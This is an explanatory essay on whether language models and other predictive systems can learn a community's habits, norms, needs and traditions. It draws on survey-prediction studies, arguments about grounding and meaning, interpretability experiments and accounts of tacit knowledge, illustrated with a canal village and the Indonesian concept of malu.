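# Whether predictive systems can model the needs and traditions of a community

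## What it means to predict a community and to understand one

A predictive system is a computer program that finds regularities in past records and uses them to estimate something its users do not yet know, such as the next word of a text, a person's answer to a survey question, or whether a family will need help next year. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are predictive systems, and so are the scoring systems that public offices run on tax, health or housing records. Suppose a farmer at the lower end of a village canal asks a chatbot whether she may open her sluice tonight. It is a dry year, the households take water in turn, and the neighbour whose turn it is has had a death in the family and will not be in his field.

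A current chatbot will answer fluently, probably explaining that canal villages often rotate turns, that an unused turn commonly passes down the line, and that she should ask first. All of this may be true of canal villages in general. Whether it is true of hers depends on whether people there treat a turn missed through mourning as given up, whom she would have to ask, and the history between the two families. The dispute is over how much of that a system can learn from records. In *Culture in the Code*, an anthropologist's critique of AI design, Schmer-Galunder (2026) rejects the idea that an observer can infer what people value from what they visibly do. That idea is one premise behind the expectation that a program that has processed enough writing about how people live will lack only a few local details.

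### How predictive systems learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is about 2.5 if p was 8% and about 0.2 if p was 80%. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answer.

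A language model learns facts and customs during training because they help it predict how a sentence about irrigation will continue. Which customs it learns depends on what people wrote down and where developers collected it. In Dolma, an openly published training collection of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of the material came from an archive of public web pages. If nobody has written down a canal committee's rules, such a collection will not contain them.

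After pre-training, the model only continues text, so it might follow the farmer's question with three more questions, as on a web forum. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these. Other people then compare rival answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as turning a request and an answer into one number. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The people who compare answers therefore help decide what counts as a good answer about water turns, even though they may never have seen a canal. Two villages might also rate the same answer in opposite ways, and a single number cannot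 reflect that unless the request makes clear which village is asking.

Systems that learn from administrative records use tables in which each row is a person and each column is something an office recorded, such as age, income or address. One column holds the outcome. The program searches for combinations of the other columns that went with the outcome in the past, and developers test it on people whose rows they had set aside. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test under unusually good conditions. In a contest that drew 147 researchers, teams tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The best program using registers, which covered about 6 million people, identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out did have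 one. These two figures combine into an F1 score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The best program using a survey of 1,382 people scored 0.76.

Part of that gap arose because more of the survey's members had children. Correcting for this lowered the survey score to 0.63, but the survey-based program still made fewer errors when the researchers compared both programs on the same people. The survey had asked people whether they meant to have children, which the registers did not record, and the answers to that question alone gave a score of 0.64.

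### Habits, norms, needs, values and traditions

Researchers who test language models on "culture" often don't define the word. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of over 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined it. The papers measured proxies such as stated values or demographics. The word covers at least five different things, which are recorded in different ways.

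A habit is something people do regularly, whatever they think of it and whatever others expect. Habits leave the most data, because a meter on a sluice or a phone log records them without anyone having to describe them.

A social norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a norm in this sense, since people would do it whatever their neighbours did. A log of behaviour does not distinguish norms from such habits, and it can miss a norm entirely. Among the starving Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect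 a share of the catch. A record of shared meals would have been nearly empty, even though the duty to share was the reason they hunted alone. Surveys of people's own opinions can also miss what sustains a norm. In one study, every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. On Bicchieri's account, such beliefs about others, rather than private approval, keep a norm going.

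A need is what a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they ask for it or can pay for it. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this from the instrumental sense, in which an arsonist needs a match, and from wanting, since people want things they do not need and may not want what they need. Requests and purchases are therefore poor measures of need, and offices use proxies instead, such as past spending on care to estimate illness. An outside expert cannot simply overrule the people concerned, either. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment. The equipment is the better candidate for a need because it serves their health, but it would be odd to insist on giving it to them.

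A value is something people consider worth pursuing or protecting, even when they fall short of it. People state their values in interviews and speeches, and analysts also infer them from choices, but these inferences can easily be wrong. A household that draws less than its share of water may be showing restraint, or it may have a broken pump. Schmer-Galunder also objects that old records reflect what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist.

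A tradition is a practice handed down together with the reasons, disputes and revisions that its members attach to it. Suppose a household gives its water turn to a bereaved neighbour, who gives a turn back the following summer. The water log would show two irregular entries a year apart, but not the obligation that connects them. Schmer-Galunder, drawing on Marcel Mauss's study of gifts, holds that the delay makes such an exchange a gift, since an immediate return would make it a trade. Written accounts capture more than the log, but Plum and colleagues adopt a definition of culture as a contested field, and a written account may preserve only the writer's version. Some of the practice may also be tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it.

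### Four things a system might get right

A system can be right about a group's average answer, the differences between groups, how much people within a group vary, or what one person should do in one case. Suppose the canal serves ten households, five near its head and five at its tail, and somebody asks each how many hours a turn should last in a dry week. The table compares three invented predictions with their answers.

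| | Head households (hours) | Tail households (hours) | Village average | Gap between groups | Average error per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 2 | |
| Village average for all | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Group average for each group | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Right range, wrong households | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.4 |

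Every prediction gets the village average right. Predicting 5 hours for every household hides the disagreement between head and tail. Predicting each group's average shows the disagreement but makes each side look unanimous, which is one form of flattening. The prediction in the bottom row has the right average, gap and range, but it attributes a wish for 6 hours to a household that wants 2. It also has the largest error per household, so anyone who ranked the predictions by that error would choose a flattened one.

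In one study, a language model predicted some features of a community's survey answers much better than others. For *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 answer 22 new survey questions in the role of 1,271 residents of Baltimore City and Baltimore County, and registered the predictions before anyone put the questions to people. They then compared how the questions ranked in the model's answers and in the human answers, using a correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.71 for the average answer, 0.88 for the difference between city and county, 0.31 for how much answers varied, and 0.08 for the difference between conservatives and liberals. The last figure may partly reflect how little the two political groups differed on these questions, since even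 random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35 on that measure. For how much answers varied, the human halves correlated at 0.92, so unreliable human data does not explain the model's low correlation there.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined how well language models predicted particular people's answers in four datasets. The models included GPT-4.1 and one that researchers had trained further on 170 social science experiments. In the dataset used to compare averages, GPT-4.1's average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the human average. Across all four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people departed from the average. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of that variation was stable, so most of what the model missed there was not noise. Predicting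 the average answer for everybody scored better than the language model in every dataset. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but its already small success at matching people to their own answers fell by more than half. Of the 52 empirical studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 had checked only averages.

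Giving advice requires still more. A system could predict all ten households' answers without error and still be unable to advise the farmer about a mourner's turn, because nobody asked about that and because what people say a turn should be does not settle what she may do tonight. Knowing how groups differ is not enough either. Plum and colleagues describe tests in which language models, since superseded, could report that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice accordingly.

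### Prediction, understanding and experience

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that whether a system understands matters even if its advice is reliably good. Its example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A 95% score on past cases helps her only if those cases resemble this one, and which cases resemble it depends on the disease, which she is trying to identify. The farmer is in the same position, because a chatbot's record on missed turns is useful only to someone who already knows whether missing a turn because of mourning is like missing one because of laziness.

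The doctor wants some assurance about how the model reached its answer, and philosophers' accounts of understanding describe the kinds of assurance available. Some accounts require a grasp of what would happen if a cause were different. Others require an ability to cope with new variations, to see how the parts of a subject fit together, or to find the rule beneath many cases. All of these differ from forecasting well. A program fed with meter readings may guess well how many households will cheat this week without grasping why the rotation exists, and a canal elder who knows exactly why may guess badly.

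Researchers can sometimes look for such a basis inside a model. Queloz and Beckmann recount an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from late 2024. The model was given a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The experimenters traced the path from symptoms to answer through internal activity that represented preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy. When they suppressed that activity, the leading suggestion changed to a symptom of a rival diagnosis. This is decent evidence of something more than word association, for one type of case. Comparable evidence for the canal would be an answer that depends on an internal representation of the obligation between two households and changes when experimenters suppress it. It is fairly safe to infer that a person who explains a rule well can also apply it, but Queloz and Beckmann caution that several mechanisms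 of uneven quality usually produce a model's answer together, so a model that explains a rule well may still apply it badly.

Whether any of this counts as understanding remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided, partly over whether a system that has learned from text alone can grasp meaning at all. Whether such a system has conscious experience is a separate question. A visitor at a village funeral may be moved to tears without knowing why the mourners walk in that order. The accounts of understanding above concern abilities and internal organisation, so a system could in principle meet them without feeling anything.

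### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show what understanding a community would require and whether a given kind of record could ever supply it, but not the error rate of a model in use. Comparisons with surveys can measure that error for averages, group differences and range, but only on questions the survey's designers thought to ask. Studies of simulated respondents, in which a model answers as a person of a given description, test whether it could stand in for people. A close match may only mean that the model was trained on the published results, which is why Bafna and colleagues committed to predictions before the human answers existed.

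When community members write the questions and judge the answers, they catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but the results depend on who takes part, because members disagree. Experiments that add local documents to a model or train it on a local language can isolate a cause. If the answers improve, missing data was at least part of the problem. Audits of systems that estimate people's needs compare the recorded proxy with a more direct measure of harm, so they are only as good as that measure. Only trials and deployments can show what happens when people act on the advice, such as whether the crop survives and neighbours stay on good terms. They are slow and local, and their results may not carry over to another district or a later model.

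## Whether text alone can carry meaning

Indonesian speakers use the word *malu* for feelings that English separates into shame, embarrassment and shyness. Suppose that people in one village also expect a guest to show malu by refusing the first offer of food. A language model trained on a large amount of Indonesian text can define the word and use it grammatically. Researchers disagree about what meaning is, and the answer determines whether the word means anything in the model's output and whether it means what those villagers mean by it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

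### Arguments that it cannot

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes his imagined room, in which a person who knows no Chinese has baskets of Chinese characters and a book of rules. People outside pass characters in, and the person uses the rules to choose which ones to pass back. To a Chinese speaker outside, the exchange is a perfect conversation. Searle argued that a computer handles symbols only by such formal rules, and that a person could follow them all without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that following the rules is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

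Critics replied that the person is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and do the work without the room, and would still understand no Chinese. Later he took up the objection that many simple processors working in parallel might understand where a single one does not. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts his reply, in which he imagined a gymnasium full of people following rules, where neither the people nor the gymnasium would understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and microphones. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's view that these would supply "just more Chinese", because the computer would receive their signals as further symbols. His answers rely heavily on intuition. No single nerve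 cell understands Chinese, yet a brain made of nerve cells can, so a whole system might understand even if none of its parts do.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used John Searle's Chinese room to pose a narrower question, which he called the symbol grounding problem: how could symbols have meaning for the system itself? The Chinese speaker outside the room supplies the meaning of the conversation, so Harnad called that meaning "parasitic" on what she knows. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, holds that a person can escape this circle by learning what some words stand for through perceiving and handling things, then learning the rest from definitions. On this account, a speaker could learn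 malu, a Malay and Indonesian word for shame or shyness, from words for faces, food and elders, even though nobody can point at it. A model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from. Many current chatbots also take images, which may help with "food" but helps much less with why someone might refuse it out of malu.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never been above water taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk well, but when the other islander reports a bear attack, it cannot connect the words to anything and so cannot work out useful advice. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*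 (Rhee, 2026) sets out the definitions behind the story. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only form, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The bear story turned out to be a poor forecast of what models would be able to do. People have written a lot about bears, and current chatbots can give sensible advice about them. The story still applies to matters that nobody on the cable has discussed, which may well include a village's rule about guests.

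In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that recombine pieces of language according to probabilities. As Rhee summarises their argument, the resulting text can be fluent without any connection to meaning. The reader then makes sense of it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. A village elder who reads a well-written paragraph on malu may fill it out with her own knowledge of whom one must not embarrass, and credit the model with that knowledge. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of understanding, though Freire and colleagues add that some of these attributions may be correct.

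### Meaning as a place among other concepts

The octopus argument fails if meaning does not require a connection to objects. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) note that "justice" has no object to point at. Even "postage stamp" does not get its meaning from the stamps people have seen, since a country could issue stamps that were made of glass or existed only online. People would still call these stamps if they paid for them and used them to have a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others, as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery. Reference to an object is an optional part of that role.

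Text could supply such relations. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) traces the method to the linguistic idea that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and then adjusts the numbers to fit the surrounding sentence. "Play" therefore gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Piantadosi and Hill argue that people's concepts produced the text, so a program can work back from the text to the concepts, much as astronomers can work back from the moon's path to gravity. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on text reproduced much of the structure of human colour space without access to any colours.

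Conceptual role theory suits malu well, because the word's role includes its links to elders, guests, blushing, gossip and refusing food, and a model could learn many of these from Indonesian writing. Piantadosi and Hill concede that models lack some human abilities, such as knowing the goals and desires behind people's words and simulating how their own behaviour would change a situation. These abilities are a large part of malu, since a person who has it foresees embarrassment and acts to prevent it. But Piantadosi and Hill treat meaning as a matter of degree, so a model could still have some of the concept.

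The theory leaves open whose concept the model has acquired. Suppose national newspapers mostly use malu about disgraced officials, while the villagers mostly use it about guests. A model could distinguish the two roles only if its training text included both.

### Reference through a community's use

Even if reference is necessary for meaning, a speaker may not need any contact with the thing they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A student named Luke texts a friend the same sentence, having just read it in a one-line article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is wrong, but his word still refers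 to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to those who can.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training text consists of words with histories of use, not just bare form, and that those histories might give the model's words reference even if the model has no access to them. Whether they do depends on whether a language model counts as a member of a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen take a chatbot's ordinary-seeming conversation as initial evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved it. One objection is that a model has no intention to refer to anyone. They reply that Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem and refers to Peano anyway, so intentions of that kind do not settle what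 a word refers to. Bender and Koller held, in their octopus argument, that a model cannot learn how words connect to the world. That could still be true, because Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words are connected to it.

On this theory, a chatbot's word "malu" refers to malu because its use of the word descends from Indonesian speakers. Referring to malu is a modest achievement, given how little Luke needed. Even so, a chatbot that told a visitor to show malu by eating at once would be making a false statement about malu and giving bad advice. Because the statement refers to malu, the villagers could correct it, but that doesn't make it likely to be true. Speakers can defer to a forester on whether a tree is an elm, but the authorities on malu are the people who hold one another to it, and a chatbot usually has no way to ask them.

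### What training selects a model to track

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for the connection inside the model. They first set out their view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), where "vector" means a list of numbers like those a model computes with. The 2026 version, as Rhee describes it, separates five things that people have called grounding: connections to things in the world, to perception and movement, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, and to stored knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the connection to things in the world as central. Unlike Harnad, they deny that it requires direct perception. They also deny that relations among words are enough to create it.

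They set two conditions instead. An internal state of the model must carry information about something in the world through some causal route, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Biologists similarly say that the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is why hearts have persisted. For a language model, the causal route runs through people, since events affect what people do and write, and their writing affects the numbers inside the model. The selection happens in training, which keeps whatever improves the model's predictions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that such a history also allows for error. If a state's function is to represent malu, it is a mistake when the state becomes active for something else.

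A model could therefore have a grounded representation of malu if real cases of malu influenced what Indonesians wrote and training preserved the relevant internal state because it helped predict that writing. But pre-training rewards predicting text, and a state might predict newspaper stories about disgrace without tracking what happens between guests and hosts. Post-training could change what training selects for. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the 2023 version of the argument held that training on human feedback deepens grounding, although some models can achieve it in limited domains without such training. If so, it matters whether the people rating the answers know the practice. The same paper raises the question of what grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on that question.

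Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. Their formal test of when this works compares two sets of claims about a person's situation *h*. P_human(*h*) contains the claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable written material, and P_AI(*h*) contains the claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The output is sound if P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), meaning that the written material supports every claim in the output.

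People in different situations may type the same words. An answer that is sound for all of them can contain only claims that are sound in every one of those situations. Suppose a family in mourning misses its turn for water. In one village the turn passes to the next household, while in another the family keeps it. If farmers in both villages type the same question, the only sound answer leaves that point open or asks where the farmer lives. Because the test of soundness compares output with written material, a true statement about a custom that nobody has recorded would count as unsound, and a false statement found in a respected book could pass.

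### What researchers have found inside models

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models, believes that thought experiments cannot settle the question and that researchers should examine what models represent. Beckmann and Queloz have assembled much of the evidence. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and that reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form, which shows that the pattern influenced the output. Researchers still debate how reliably the method they used identifies a model's own concepts. Since the model also processes images, the finding does not show what text alone can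 provide.

An experiment with the board game Othello is a cleaner test. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and one move can flip many discs. In 2023 researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model based on the design of GPT-2, on written lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in the quarter of possible games that they had kept out of its training. They then trained small programs, called probes, to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the error rate was as low as 1.7%. A second team found that much simpler probes worked almost perfectly if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When the researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

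Othello-GPT is good evidence against the claim that prediction from text can produce only word association. It is weaker evidence about communities, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, while what villagers write doesn't determine who owes whom a favour or which guest gave offence last year. Beckmann and Queloz warn against extending the result to an open and noisy world. They also report that the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb were enough.

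Models can also learn a general rule. In another experiment, a small model learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, which works like adding hours on a clock. It first memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer almost all the unseen sums correctly. Researchers found that it was now turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. It learned to do this only when training penalised large internal numbers, which favoured a compact method over a memorised table. Customs are rarely as regular as addition, and a rule about guests may have exceptions that no compact method would produce.

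A good internal representation does not guarantee a good answer either, because weaker mechanisms also contribute to the output. Beckmann and Queloz report a case in which researchers found a mechanism that correctly handled the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the premises sounded, could override it. A model might have a fair representation of malu and still answer a villager's question from a general stereotype about politeness.

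### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Teachers often ask for a definition to find out whether a pupil has understood a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works with people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

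*f*\* is the correct way of sorting cases under a concept, and *F*ₕ is the set of ways people sort them. A set of questions is a "keystone" if *f*\* is the only member of *F*ₕ that answers all of them correctly, and no smaller set would do. A language model may sort cases in a way that is not in *F*ₕ, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call these errors potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

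"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When they judged whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

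In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be almost perfectly consistent and still use a concept incorrectly.

Mancoridis and colleagues gave no human error rate, so these rates do not measure how far the models fell short of people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Newer models have since replaced all seven, but the argument about testing applies to any model whose errors may differ from human ones. It is stronger for malu than for haiku, because no textbook fixes the correct answers for malu. A village would learn little about whether a chatbot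 understood malu by asking it for a definition. The village would have to try many cases, such as a guest who arrives hungry after a long journey or a host who is poorer than the guest, and compare the chatbot's judgements with its own.

### When a community has written little

The original octopus had only one pair of islanders to imitate. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) describes two pairs of friends who take turns using the cable, each pair with its own shared past and way of talking. The octopus learns both patterns. Another shipwreck then separates a third pair, and when the new arrival on one island asks whether a friend is on the other, the octopus has never encountered a message between these two.

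The octopus could deny that the friend is there, which would amount to refusing to serve the newcomer's group. It could answer in the style of the pairs it knows. The newcomer would notice that the replies made little sense, but might decide that the shipwreck had affected the friend's mind, not that somebody else was answering. Saha and colleagues compare this to the invented answers that models give more often about under-represented cultures. The octopus could also alternate between listening and answering on a fixed schedule, which they compare to training models further on selected cultural data. However, new arrivals would not keep to the schedule. They prefer an octopus that notices when a pattern is unfamiliar, keeps the conversation going while it learns, and resumes answering once it is confident. They call the corresponding ability in people and machines meta-cultural competence.

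Their argument suggests that a good test would include unfamiliar cultures, because a model that does well on questions about cultures covered in its training data may still be unable to handle a new one. The octopus story is a poor guide to giving advice, however, because the octopus succeeds if nobody detects it, whereas a villager would be better served by a system that stated it had no experience of her village. The preferred method also requires the newcomers to send enough messages to learn from, and the octopus still knows nothing of life above water.

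If reference depends on how a speech community uses words, it matters whose use appears in the model's training text. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could make the reference of some of its words indeterminate. If a village has its own word that nobody has written down, no history of use connects the model to that word. If only officials and visiting scholars have written about the village, the model may refer to the right practice but describe it as those outsiders did.

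A local use of a common word is the hardest case to notice. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. People on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. They would say the same everyday things about it as we do, but they would be referring to something else. A chatbot and a villager might likewise agree on almost every sentence about malu but disagree about whether a guest should eat. It is hard to say whether the villagers have a different meaning for the word or a different rule about the same feeling, but the guest needs to know about the difference either way.

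The other theories raise a similar problem. With little local text, a model can learn few of the relations that make up the villagers' concept, so it will tend to fill the gaps from the wider Indonesian concept. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a model never learns a distinction that does not help it predict the next token. If the village contributed a few hundred sentences to a collection of trillions of tokens, distinguishing the village's use of malu would hardly improve the model's predictions.

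A villager can fix part of this problem by explaining the local rule in her question. Luke needed only one sentence to refer to Peano, and her explanation would likewise connect the chatbot's answer to her neighbours' use of the word. But the chatbot would have only her statement of the rule, so it would have to guess whether the rule applied to a child, a sick guest or a close relative.

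## Whether a community's unwritten knowledge can be learned from records

When a villager explains a local rule to a chatbot, she can pass on only what she can put into words. Many philosophers and social scientists have held that members of a community know far more than that. Their work supports a simple argument against relying on language models for local advice:

1. Part of what a community's members know is unwritten.
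2. A language model learns only from records.
3. A language model therefore lacks that part of what the members know.

Unwritten knowledge can affect what people write, and a model may be able to work it out from those effects. Few English speakers could explain why they say "a big old red barn" and never "a red old big barn", but their sentences follow the rule for ordering adjectives, so a model can learn it from them. Budding (2025) says in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that there is fairly robust evidence that models represent grammatical rules. Unwritten knowledge is therefore impossible to learn from records only if it leaves too little trace in them. How much of a community's knowledge leaves too little trace depends on why nobody has written it down.

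### Why people leave knowledge unwritten

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known explanation of why some knowledge stays unwritten in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates the point with Cook Ding, who carves oxen in a Chinese parable some 2,300 years old. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he just pushed. He carves perfectly but could not write instructions that would let an apprentice do the same. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they interviewed specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules for programs called expert systems. The programs succeeded in some narrow fields, but the rules left out much of what the specialists relied on.

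In his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*, the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott used cookery to make a similar distinction. A recipe book contains technical knowledge, which its author can state as rules. Cooks also have practical knowledge, which exists only in use and is learned by working beside someone who has it. Oakeshott thought that every skilled activity involves both, so a beginner who has only the book lacks the practical knowledge needed to apply it.

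The philosopher Peter Winch, who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, extended the point from skills to concepts. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, take from Winch's 1958 book *The Idea of a Social Science* the claim that social life and conceptual life are two aspects of the same thing. The canal villagers have the concept of a missed turn because they share an arrangement in which a household can miss one, and because neighbours object when somebody counts wrongly. Wittgenstein called such a shared background a form of life. A stranger could memorise the rule and still not know what the villagers would count as following it.

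The anthropologist Clifford Geertz was more concerned with what an outside observer leaves out. He took the term "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a twitch, a wink and a parody of a wink all involve the same contraction of the eyelid. A thin description records the contraction, while a thick one also explains what it meant to the people involved. Schmer-Galunder recounts how Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali. On a thin description, two birds with metal spurs fight to the death while men bet on them. A thick description adds that the birds stood for their owners' masculinity, that the men were often the most prominent in the community, and that holding an illegal fight was a way to resist the government's plans for modernisation. A man might stake a large part of his yearly income at even odds on a bird that was clearly outmatched. He did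 so to show loyalty and save face, but anyone who had only the betting records would think he was a bad gambler.

Geertz published all of this, so a model can learn it from his account. The cockfight shows that records of behaviour alone are not enough, but it does not show that writing can never convey what an act means. A model may represent a community that has had a careful ethnographer much better than it represents neighbouring communities.

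The political scientist James Scott described what can happen when people act on an incomplete record. He called practical knowledge *metis*, a Greek word, and defined it as "the kind of knowledge that can come only from practical experience" (quoted in Li 2026, *Metis AI*). In one of his examples, retold by Schmer-Galunder, eighteenth-century German foresters treated a forest as a quantity of timber. They planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became a world standard. It took several generations for people to see that the soil had deteriorated and that the trees were more vulnerable to storms and disease. A canal committee that replaced its customs with a schedule based on metered flow might likewise see good figures for years before it found out what the customs had been for.

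### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could state but have not, perhaps because they keep it secret or have not noticed that it matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which was essential, but people could follow the habit without knowing the reason. The explanation was later published, so a model can now learn it. Collins and Thorne add that a field keeps producing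 new habits like this as it advances, so the written account is always incomplete.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the abilities and limits of the body. According to Cheng, Collins thinks that someone could in principle write down all the physics of riding a bicycle, but that no rider could calculate fast enough to use it.

Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person gets by living among the members of a group and has to keep up to date as the group changes. Collins and Thorne illustrate it by comparing a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the occasion, and people may take the wrong one as hostile, mad or a joke.

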